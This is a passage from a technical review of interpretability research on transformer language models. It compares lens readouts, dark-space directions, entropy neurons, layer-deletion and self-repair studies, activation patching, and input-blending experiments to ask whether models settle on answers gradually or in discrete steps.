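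The researchers tested two open models on 8,128 token positions from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of layers, counting back from the last, in which each reading's top token matched the model's final prediction.

| Reading | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3% | 11% |
| J-lens | 9% | 9% |
| Later layers, no further attention | 58% | 58% |
| Later layers, attention to earlier tokens only | 82% | 81% |

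With either lens, the average prediction seems to settle in roughly the last tenth of the network. When the reading includes the later layers, the prediction seems to settle before the middle. But that reading does much of the remaining computation itself, so the earlier settling does not mean that the model had decided by then. If Gu and colleagues removed every restriction from the reading, it would be the model itself and would match the output at every layer.

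The strictest version is the most informative. It shows that a position can usually reach the model's final choice without collecting more information from other tokens after a point slightly before the middle of the network. This agrees with the arithmetic example from Csordás and colleagues, in which earlier tokens stopped mattering at about the same relative depth. By then, the position seems to have the information it needs for the answer, although later layers may still have to combine it.

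The late lens results are therefore compatible with the view that the second half of the network works on information already present. Researchers who say the late layers decide the answer usually look at which token leads the readout, as Hu did in finding late commitment layers, while those who say these layers only refine it look at the size of the updates, the influence of one layer on the next, and the average distance from the final distribution. The two views conflict only if refining means the answer was fixed before the late layers ran, and none of these measurements shows that it was.

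*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) separates deciding on the top token from refining the distribution, in models that run the same block of layers several times. It adds up the KL divergence between successive outputs and calculates how much of the total comes after the top token has stopped changing. In three such models, working on problems from the MATH dataset, the share was 73 to 88 percent, so most of the change in the distribution came after the top token was settled. Ordinary transformers have different weights in each layer and may behave differently.

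Even a tiny change in the distribution can change the answer. In an example from Gu and colleagues, OLMo3-7B continues the phrase "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with a probability of 0.29 for "Guardian" and 0.22 for "Times". If a late layer had swapped these two probabilities and left all others alone, the KL divergence between the distributions before and after that layer would be only 0.03 bits. This would look like a minor refinement on a KL curve, but if the model always chose its most probable token, its answer would change from "Times" to "Guardian".

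## What computation can a vocabulary readout not display?

A lens curve can also rise late because the model did the computation earlier, in a form that the lens cannot translate into words. Every lens discussed so far scores vocabulary tokens, so a state that favours no particular token barely shows up in the readout. Such states still affect which words a model copies, how confident its predictions are and where it breaks a line.

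### Directions that hardly move any logit

Some directions of the residual stream affect the logits far more than others. A *singular value decomposition* separates them by writing the unembedding matrix as a product of three matrices:

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular directions that together span the residual stream. Each has a *singular value* σ_i, which Σ lists from largest to smallest, and a matching pattern of logits u_i, which has length 1. Multiplying one of these directions by the unembedding matrix gives

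W_U v_i = σ_i u_i

A step of length 1 along v_i therefore changes the logits by a vector of length σ_i. If σ_i is close to zero, a layer can add a large component along v_i without noticeably changing any token's logit.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) compares such directions to dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. It defines the *dark space* as the span of the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values, or 256 of 5,120 directions in LLaMa2 13B.

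Cancedda's experiments suggested that models use the dark space for attention sinks, although Cancedda had suspected that they use it to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the text, even when nothing there is relevant, and many heads put the surplus on the first token, which is then called an *attention sink*. In LLaMa2 13B, the MLP at layer 3 writes a very long and almost entirely dark vector at this token, and the vector stays until the last few layers.

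Removing the dark components from all tokens raised the model's loss sharply. Cancedda then swapped the dark components between different texts, and the loss did not rise sharply. The first token is the same in every text, so the swap left its dark component unchanged. Cancedda concluded that the dark space mainly serves to make attention sinks possible.

### Does the dark space carry information about the context?

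Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, looked for other uses, leaving the first token untouched in every experiment. They began with sequences of 64 random tokens repeated once, which a model can continue by copying. Over four consecutive layers, they replaced the dark part of each vector with that of the vector at the same position in another sequence.

In Qwen3-8B, the dark swap reduced copying accuracy almost to zero when the four layers began anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. As a control, the researchers swapped enough directions from the middle of the singular-value range to do the same damage to predictions on ordinary text, and this left copying largely intact. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dark swap harmed copying less, though still more than the control did.

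All the sequences had the same structure, so the swap preserved any information about position. The information it destroyed must have depended on the particular tokens. It may have been the record of the preceding token, which an induction head needs to find what to copy, but the experiment does not show which information was lost.

The researchers then tested questions in ordinary language. NQ-Swap and ConflictQA provide a passage with a false fact, and the target is the answer the passage gives. Cities, Sports and Celebrity are yes-or-no questions without a passage, so the model must rely on what it learned in training. This time the researchers shuffled the dark parts among the tokens of each text at layers 20 to 23. The table shows how often the model assigned a higher probability to the target answer than to the alternative.

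| Model | Dataset | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sports and Celebrity gave much the same results as Cities. In Qwen, shuffling the dark parts mostly stopped the model from following the passage but barely affected its recall of stored knowledge, while the control had nearly the opposite effect. The effect was much weaker in Llama, so models seem to differ in how much information the dark parts carry.

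Scaling up the dark part made both models follow the passage more often, and scaling it down made them follow it less. In Llama, the benefit of scaling up peaked early and then declined. The dark space does not seem to have this effect by suppressing stored facts. Shuffling it raised the probabilities of the stored answer and an unrelated answer of the same kind by almost the same amount.

These results are compatible with Cancedda's. In both studies, disturbing the dark space at tokens after the first did little harm, on average, to predictions on ordinary text, perhaps because few tokens in such text depend on retrieving one specific earlier token.

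The logit lens barely shows dark information until a later layer moves it into other directions. The tuned lens and the J-lens are less restricted, because their matrices can turn a direction that is dark at the output into a visible one.

### Neurons that change the confidence but not the word

Dark content affects the output indirectly, because the final normalization divides the whole vector by its size. Suppose the visible part of a vector has length 6, and the last layer adds a dark part of length 8. The total length grows from 6 to √(6² + 8²) = 10, so every logit shrinks to 60 percent of its previous value. If "trumpet" led "piano" by a margin of 5, it now leads by 3, and its probability falls from 99.3 to 95.3 percent. The order of the tokens stays the same.

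This effect can also change the shape of a lens curve. If successive layers slowly removed a large dark vector, logit-lens readouts would become steadily more confident even though the token ranking never changed.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that act through the normalization. A neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP, and when active it adds its own fixed output vector to the residual stream. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, six neurons have long output vectors that have little direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so training would probably have shrunk these if they did nothing. Other researchers had already named them *entropy neurons* because they affect how widely the model spreads probability across tokens.

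The singular values of GPT-2 Small drop almost to zero around the 755th of its 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into the remaining 13 or so. Cancedda's 5 percent rule would count 38 directions in this model as dark, about three times as many, so the boundary of the dark space is partly a convention.

To test the mechanism, the researchers set each neuron to its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated this with the normalization's scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made the change in loss much smaller for the entropy neurons but hardly affected it for 100 randomly chosen neurons, so much of the entropy neurons' effect passes through the normalization. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

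The neurons seem to work as a hedge against confident errors. When GPT-2 Small was given "Mes" and confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy", one entropy neuron became active and reduced the loss. The same neuron responds to repeated text. Holding its activation at the usual level during the repetition reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70 percent, so the neuron's response had been lowering the model's confidence. Its activation fell when the researchers disabled induction heads, which links the hedging to copying.

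Some late changes in a KL curve may therefore reflect changes in confidence that don't affect the chosen word. Later work supports this mechanism but gives it a limited role. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, retrained GPT-2 models so that a fixed scale could replace the normalization. GPT-2 Medium then became overconfident, and disabling its three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. Ordinary retraining also weakened these neurons but did not switch them off.

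Baroni and colleagues also measured the error in a common method of attributing logits to single components. Researchers often multiply an attention head's output by the unembedding matrix while treating the normalization scale as fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, this estimate differed from the head's actual direct effect, on average, by about half the size of that effect.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concludes that entropy neurons cannot account for the change in confidence caused by the training that turns models into assistants. It found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, before and after that training.

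In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) examined whether entropy neurons stop models from copying false statements. Given "Kentucky's official language is Japanese" and then the start of the same sentence, Phi-1.5 continued with "English". After the researchers disabled twelve entropy neurons, it continued with "Japanese".

Only 0.4 percent of the answers based on stored knowledge switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2 percent when the researchers disabled random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5 percent switched, compared with 0.3 percent when random neurons were disabled. Rescaling all logits equally cannot change which is largest, so these switches must come from the neurons' small direct effect on the logits or from fixed biases that the rescaling does not affect. The neurons in Llama 3 8B have relatively short output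 vectors, so vector length does not reliably identify them in every model.

### Most of the vector lies outside the J-space

The dark space covers a twentieth of the directions, but a much larger part of the residual stream can't be translated simply into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each vector as a sum of a few J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, each belonging to one token. They call the set of all such sums the *J-space*. The J-space part of the activations never accounted for more than 10 percent of their variance, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

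The remainder is the part that a short list of words does not describe. It is not dark in Cancedda's sense, because there are more J-lens directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so together they can span the whole stream.

The J-space part, though small, strongly influences what the model can report. When the researchers took the model's internal vector for a concept from its response to "Tell me about" that concept, a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the J-space part of a different item's vector brought that item into the top five predictions in 59 percent of trials. Swapping in the rest of that vector did so in 5 percent of trials, and in none when the researchers also kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

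The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, which gives the J-space part more weight in this comparison than it normally has. In an unmodified concept vector, the remainder is almost four times as long as the J-space part. The result shows that the J-space part is far more effective for its length at influencing the report, and that the remainder needs the J-space to influence the report.

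The remainder also contributes to the model's computation. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was answering questions about a Spanish passage. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers, leaving the directions for likely output words intact. This reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero in the strongest version, but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice tests or sentiment classification.

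In the clearest case, the lens misses an entire intermediate quantity. The model had to continue text wrapped at a certain width, which requires tracking the length of the current line. It broke the line at about the right place, but no number appeared among the top J-lens tokens anywhere in the prompt. In the J-space, replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the break.

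When the researchers instead asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. They found the same pattern across eleven passages. A trajectory for the line break could show the break becoming more likely, but not the counting behind it. The model may hold the count in directions that don't match the words for numbers, which would explain why the lens didn't show the count and the replacement didn't change it.

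### Concepts without a token, attention, and later words

Many concepts have no token of their own. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example of a model whose vocabulary contains only single digits. Such a model may well have an internal direction for twenty-two, but no lens can display that number as one token.

A richer vocabulary can reveal more. The reviewer's team found that in Qwen 3.6 27B, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, including lines of poetry and crossword clues. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize puns and continue rhymes. The team calls this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a lens can miss an interpretive step in one model only because no single token describes it.

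The problem is clearer with images, because an image patch has no natural next word. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models that convert image patches into vectors for a language model. Its method compares each vector with the internal vectors of words in about three million image captions. For instance, the vector for a patch showing a tall building was closest to the vector for "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories.

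An AI judge found 68 percent of the image vectors interpretable with this method, but only 24 percent with the logit lens. Under the logit lens, meaning seemed to emerge mostly late, while with the new method a majority of vectors were interpretable at every layer studied. Captions describe visible things, so their words may seem to fit too easily, and a vector counted as interpretable if just one of its five closest words fitted. Even so, a late rise in interpretability under the logit lens can clearly occur because the vectors come to resemble output words, rather than because content first appears there.

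A lens shows even less about attention patterns. An attention head compares vectors derived from the residual stream to determine how much to attend to each position, then adds only the information it retrieves from those positions. When an induction head copies "Davis", a lens can show the word appearing, but not the comparison that located it. Information used only in that comparison may never favour a token. The J-lens could in principle pick up some of it, since a change in attention also changes the output, but its readouts stayed qualitatively the same when Gurnee and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed.

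Some states also carry information for use at later positions. The review describes a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and recalls facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the name itself, before the text has established which fact is needed. Neither word is likely to come next, so a lens aimed at the next token is unlikely to show them. The J-lens was built to include later words, and the review attributes most of its measured advantage to this, because versions limited to one position were only slightly better than the logit lens.

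### How far does the J-lens reach?

The reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it, but expects the lens to miss concepts and produce false positives. The reviewer says the lens shows some of the quantities a model stores but little about how the model computes them.

The main tests replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B for multilingual questions and typos but not for poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of experimental error or a weaker model. On multi-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy because they used closely related pairs, such as France and Paris.

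The failed replication on GPT-2 is more discouraging. The J-lens ranked the model's next token worse than the logit lens did at all eleven layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Building the lens from five times as much text made no difference. The J-lens is also weak at matching the next token in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on GPT-2 it was worse than the logit lens even at predicting later words, which it should do well.

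The J-lens beat the logit lens at seven of the eleven layers when it kept only the largest 1 percent of its matrix entries. But across 60 prompts, its top prediction was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Such tokens are often right by chance, so a lens can achieve a good rank even if its output doesn't depend on the prompt. A blank or meaningless J-lens readout in a small model is therefore poor evidence that the layer has done nothing.

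### When hidden work becomes visible

The readout jumps when a late layer writes out hidden results, even if earlier layers produced them gradually. Copying could produce such a jump in Qwen3-8B, where the dark space matters from the early layers on. Late writing might also help explain why GPT-2's readouts showed the pattern only in the upper half of the network in nostalgebraist's test on repeated text.

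The opposite happens when hidden work leaks out slowly, as in Model B. The layers don't even need to copy anything, because a slow rotation is enough. Suppose an early layer has finished the answer and stored it at right angles to the direction that separates "trumpet" from "piano", and each of the next nine layers turns it by 10 degrees towards that direction. The share of the margin that the logit lens can read after k of these layers is

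visible share = sin(k × 10°)

This gives 17 percent after one layer, 50 percent after three, 77 percent after five and 100 percent after nine. The curve climbs smoothly although the answer never changes. A lens that undid the rotation at each layer would show the complete answer from the start.

Changing the lens can also change where a real computation appears to start. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model whose internal units are designed to be easy to interpret. The model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Oskin decoded what each layer (numbered from 0) added to the residual stream. With the logit lens, words related to the contrast between "best" and "worst" appeared only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, "worst" appeared in the output of the MLP at layer 3, and "opposite" ranked first for the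 MLP at layer 5.

This is a single prompt in a small, unusual model, and the early signs are weak, with "worst" ranking fifth at layer 3, behind "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". The comparison also favours the tuned lens, because Oskin read the logit lens only at the final token but chose the most relevant position for each tuned-lens reading. The choice of position alone doesn't explain the shift, though, because the entries for "worst" at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5 come from the final token.

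Oskin interprets the middle layers as working out an abstract contrast that the last layers turn into a word. But the tuned lens tends to predict results before the model has computed them, and it may have done so here because the famous phrase makes "worst" easy to guess. An experimenter could test this by replacing "best" in the residual stream after layer 3 and checking whether the model still outputs "worst".

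## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or patched?

A lens curve describes the states a model passes through. In an intervention, researchers change one of those states or remove a layer, then check whether the answer changes. Removing a layer that performs a decisive step should change the answer, while removing one of many layers that make overlapping improvements should only make it less likely.

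Deleting layers distinguishes the two models that choose between "trumpet" and "piano". Deleting the layer where Model B derives the instrument leaves a margin of 0, even though all six layers where the lens curve rises still run. In Model A, deleting any one of the six layers where the curve rises leaves a margin of 5. Real networks are harder to test because other layers can make up for the missing one and because a deletion creates states that never occurred in training.

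### Deleting or swapping single layers

Lad and colleagues intervened on every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers each. They deleted a layer by letting the residual stream bypass it, and swapped two neighbouring layers by running the later one first. Outside the most sensitive layers at the two ends, 72 to 95 percent of the top predictions stayed the same.

This looks like evidence against decisive layers, but the figures are averages over many tokens. Suppose every token's prediction in a 24-layer model depends on exactly one layer, and that this layer differs evenly from token to token. Deleting any single layer then changes about 4 percent of the predictions and leaves 96 percent intact. In general,

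average number of layers a prediction depends on = Σ (share of predictions that change when layer ℓ is deleted)

where the sum runs over all layers. If each of 24 deletions changed between 5 and 28 percent of the predictions, the average token would depend on 1.2 to 6.7 layers. The result is therefore compatible with a few decisive layers per token. It is also compatible with refinement, because a near tie can flip when any small contribution is missing. Margins for individual tokens would be more informative. With a decisive layer, one deletion should remove most of a token's margin, while with refinement each deletion should remove a little.

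In the middle of the network, swapping two adjacent layers did less damage than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations can run in either order, as the six layers of Model A could. But swapping adjacent layers doesn't test the order of steps that are further apart. If a circuit has one step at layer 5 and the next at layer 9, no single swap changes their order.

Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions of every model and left the output spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, since it converts token vectors into the form the rest of the network uses. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the first layer determines anything about the answer, because a deletion can ruin a prediction just by giving the later layers an input they cannot process.

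### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed that models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining pieces of words and names | Early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Building features such as word meaning | A classifier that tells apart two senses of "bank" works best in the middle layers |
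| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85 percent of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removing unsuitable candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber the promoting ones in the last few layers |

The middle transition depends partly on a vocabulary readout. The researchers multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to find promoting and suppressing neurons. This method can't identify a neuron that prepares the answer in directions that barely affect the matrix's output. The third stage may therefore begin where work on the prediction becomes visible in the vocabulary, after the model has already started it.

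A comparison of swapped layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B avoids this problem. When an MLP in the second stage ran one place early, its output was more like the usual output of the layer it displaced than like its own usual output. In the third stage, swapped MLPs kept producing their usual output, which was nearly unrelated to that of their neighbours. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a shift from iterative refinement to specialized work.

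Csordás and colleagues also found a change near the middle of most models when they skipped layers, but they concluded that refinement happens in the second half. The two groups roughly agree on where the change occurs but describe it in almost opposite ways. Both could be right if the late layers each use different features to improve the same prediction.

The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls the four stages a hypothesis, while an earlier revision called them a framework. "Hypothesis" fits the evidence better, because deleting and swapping layers shows which depths are sensitive but not what the layers there do.

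### Other layers can fill in

When researchers remove part of a language model, later parts often compensate, which is called *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deleted single attention layers and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for backups to develop.

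Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same when they removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

Part of this repair comes from the final normalization and doesn't depend on later layers responding. Suppose the final vector has a component of 6 towards the answer and 8 in other directions. Its length is 10, so normalization scales the answer component to 0.60. If we remove a head that supplied 2 of the 6, the component falls to 4 and the length to √(4² + 8²) ≈ 8.9. The normalized component is now 0.45, compared with 0.40 if the length had stayed at 10, so the shorter length restores about a quarter of the loss. Rushing and Nanda also found a small number of neurons that normally erase part of a head's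 output and erase less when the head is removed.

Because of self-repair, robustness to deleting a layer is only weak evidence against a decisive step. Suppose one layer supplies the entire margin of 6 in the normal run, and a backup supplies 5 only if that layer is missing. Deleting the layer then lowers the margin by just 1, the same loss as in Model A.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that iterative inference would explain self-repair, because later layers would keep reducing whatever error remained. But a backup circuit would explain it too. Self-repair also seems limited, since McGrath and colleagues found that deleting a layer affected only a few later layers.

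### Layers that cancel the previous layer

Some layers partly undo the preceding layer's work even without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates of all pairs of layers on about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the updates of neighbouring layers pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. For two updates of equal length, −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and developed during pretraining.

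To test whether the next layer responds directly, the researchers scaled one layer's update in the next layer's input. The larger the update, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. They then used the next layer's Jacobian to find out which directions it cancels. If a layer responds to a small change Δ by adding λΔ, then

change remaining after the next layer = (1 + λ)Δ

Many of the strongest directions in the first layer's update had a λ near −1, so the next layer removed them almost completely. Others had a λ around 0.5, so the next layer strengthened them by about half.

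This is another reason a model can keep working after a deletion. If the next layer would have removed some content anyway, deleting that content makes no difference one layer later. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's whole update, the next layer wrote partly in the missing direction, most clearly in the early layers. They caution that the removal puts the model in an unnatural state and that the response may come from unrelated self-repair.

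The study also limits how far the deletion and swapping results generalize. GPT-2 does not show this correction, and Pythia was not among the seven families tested. Swapping layers in Llama or Gemma would run the correction before the update it corrects, so it may do more damage than in GPT-2.

Corrections between neighbouring layers don't fit a simple picture of refinement, in which later layers keep each small improvement. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only the one for "million". They did not test this idea. If it is right, a lens applied between the two layers would show candidates that the second layer then removes.

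### A country that passes through one layer

Activation patching can be more specific than deletion, because it replaces one piece of information with another, so researchers can predict a particular new answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) used it on two-step puzzles in Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 46 layers. A typical prompt lists pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris." and ends with "Oshawa,". The answer is Ottawa, and the unstated intermediate step is Canada.

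The researchers used two prompts, one asking for the capital of the country containing Birmingham and the other for the calling code of the country containing EPFL, a Swiss university. They copied the output of selected attention heads at the last position from the calling-code prompt into the capital prompt. If those heads carry the finished answer, the model should lean towards a calling code. If they carry the country, it should lean towards Bern, the answer to neither prompt.

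The model's predictions shifted towards the capital of the new country. One pair of heads at layer 24 had an especially strong effect. Patching this pair alone from university and calling-code prompts into city and capital prompts moved the new capital into the top ten at least 73 percent of the time, and into first place more than 40 percent of the time. Without the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

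Most of the heads that distinguished capitals from calling codes lay deeper, for instance at layers 36, 41 and 45. The MLPs with a noticeable effect also came after layer 24 and responded mainly to the kind of answer. This is good evidence that the model performs distinct operations at different depths, first bringing in the country and later selecting the required fact about it.

However, attention heads move information between tokens, so the heads at layer 24 may only copy a country that the model had already identified at the city's name. The patch shows where the transfer happens, but not whether the earlier identification was sudden. In many trials the new capital did not rank first, so other components probably also carry information about the original country.

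The circuit also depends on the prompt and the model. With two example pairs instead of twenty, the same patch had little effect. Gemma 2 2B, which is much less accurate on these puzzles, has only a weak and noisy version of the circuit.

### Comparing patches with lens curves

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used both methods on the same task. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, then gave it an entity and two relations to follow in sequence. By layer 5, the logit lens showed a high probability for the intermediate entity at the first relation. Above layer 5, the probability of the final answer rose at the second relation.

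They then replaced the layer-5 state at the first relation with a state from a different fact that led to the same intermediate entity. Early in training, this swap usually made the model's answer wrong. Later, the answer usually stayed correct, and this change coincided with the model learning to answer combinations it had not seen in training. Random noise at the same place reduced accuracy, so the model was using the state there.

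Patching confirms the lens result that the intermediate entity is available at layer 5. But the researchers chose layer 5 because of the lens curve and patched only that layer, so their result doesn't show that the entity first appears there or that patching neighbouring layers would give a different result.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares different depths in much larger models. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the expected new answer rank first in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

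In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept "spider" took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer 8, which supports the order shown by the lens. If the direction for "spider" worked only because it contained some of the answer, both swaps should work at the same depth. The earlier effect does not show how abrupt either step is, since one gradual process could follow another.

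An arithmetic prompt allows a closer comparison of the lens curve with patching. Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the J-lens ranked 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that the same depths were causally important under activation patching. But the ranks of all three numbers climbed together until about layer 71, where the curves separated. A plot of 49 alone would therefore show steady progress in layers where the model had not yet reached 21.

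Longer questions do not always follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted internal states into another prompt and had the model describe them in words. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity of a two-step question became readable at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity at 5.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can recall a likely answer before completing the chain. However, as in the readings by Gu and colleagues, the extra layers used for the reading may compute part of the answer.

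### One fact, several layers

Recalling even a one-step fact can take more than one layer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the state at the name from a given layer upward and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered "German". Over 2,000 prompts per model, that layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) patched MLP outputs into models that process images and text, and also concludes that early MLPs matter most for recalling facts.

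The lowest sufficient layer is a threshold, like the commitment layer, so it would exist even if the information had built up gradually. Hochman and colleagues therefore also searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name, giving the other layers the states of a different person, such as Bill Gates. Llama needed nearly every layer up to the sufficient one and could skip only 0.7 on average, while Qwen could skip two. For most facts, this rules out a single layer doing all the processing, but the layers involved may each do something different or repeat the same kind of operation.

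For about 80 percent of the prompts, the researchers also found a longer backup route, which ended on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. They do not know whether the models use these routes in normal runs. When they avoided the conflicting states by repeating the right person's most recent state, the main routes hardly changed, but the backup routes ended later, at layers 17.7 and 20.9 respectively. The apparent depth of a backup therefore depends partly on the unnatural states used to find it.

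Patching can also fail to single out a layer. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), researchers patched one layer at a time to recover the correct token, and no layer or band of layers stood out. In one model, StableLM-2 1.6B, patching fully restored the answer on average at every depth, including the earliest layers. The paper notes that other interventions, such as patching several consecutive layers, would be needed to tell whether the processing is distributed or happens in a local step that the patches missed. Replacing a whole state also carries over everything earlier layers added to it, so a patch can work at many depths even if one layer made the decisive change.

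## Do models turn mixed inputs into all-or-none states?

Deleting and patching layers shows what an answer depends on. To test whether a model's internal states can take intermediate values, researchers blend two inputs, such as "France" and "Japan", in varying proportions and record the state at some layer. If the state changes in proportion to the blend, a mixture with 60 percent "France" gives a state 60 percent of the way from the pure "Japan" state to the pure "France" state. If the layer's response is all-or-none, the state stays near one pure state until the blend reaches a critical proportion, then switches to the other.

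Such a switch is sudden as the proportion in the input changes, with the layer held fixed. The dispute over gradual and discrete computation is about what happens from layer to layer, with the input held fixed. A sudden change across inputs doesn't imply a sudden change across layers.

### Blending two countries

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains the most detailed experiment of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues took sixteen pairs of country names and forty sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They filled the gap with a mixture of the two countries' embeddings,

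mixed embedding = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

and increased α from 0 (pure B) to 1 (pure A). At every layer they then measured how far the state at that position had moved along the line between the two pure states:

share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

Here h(α) is the residual stream vector for the mixture α. The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer, and the measurement uses no lens.

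In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about 38 percent of the model's depth onward, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched sharply between them at a threshold. The switch was about equally sharp in all later layers. The researchers lined up the trials at their thresholds before plotting, so jumps at different values of α could not look like a gradual rise.

They also measured the width of the switch, which is the change in α that moves the share from 10 to 90 percent. The width fell steeply between about 21 and 42 percent of depth. The J-space is the small part of the state that a few J-lens directions can describe. The switch was somewhat narrower there than in the rest of the state, and its width reached its minimum earlier.

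As with averaged lens curves, an average share of 0.5 could hide individual shares near 0 and 1, so the researchers looked at individual trials with the most ambiguous mixture for each pair of countries. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, the J-space shares had split into two groups near 0 and 1, while many of the shares for the rest of the state were still near 0.5. Somewhat later, both distributions had two peaks.

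The two peaks show that the average doesn't hide undecided trials, but they result largely from the sharp switch. Suppose the share switches within a range of 0.05 in α, and the threshold is 0.45 in half of the sentences and 0.55 in the others. At α = 0.5, the share is then near 1 in the first group and near 0 in the second. If the share instead rose in proportion to α, with the same difference between sentences, the two groups would lie at about 0.55 and 0.45 and form one cluster.

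The depth at which the switch appears is less certain than its sharpness. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers, only six of which fall between 21 and 42 percent of the model's depth. In a related analysis comparing the geometry of J-lens directions between layers, they caution that sampling so few layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the transition is more gradual in some models. The same caution should apply to how the mixture experiment's results change with depth. It does not affect the sharpness in α, since each layer has its own full sweep of mixtures.

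### Stable regions in open models

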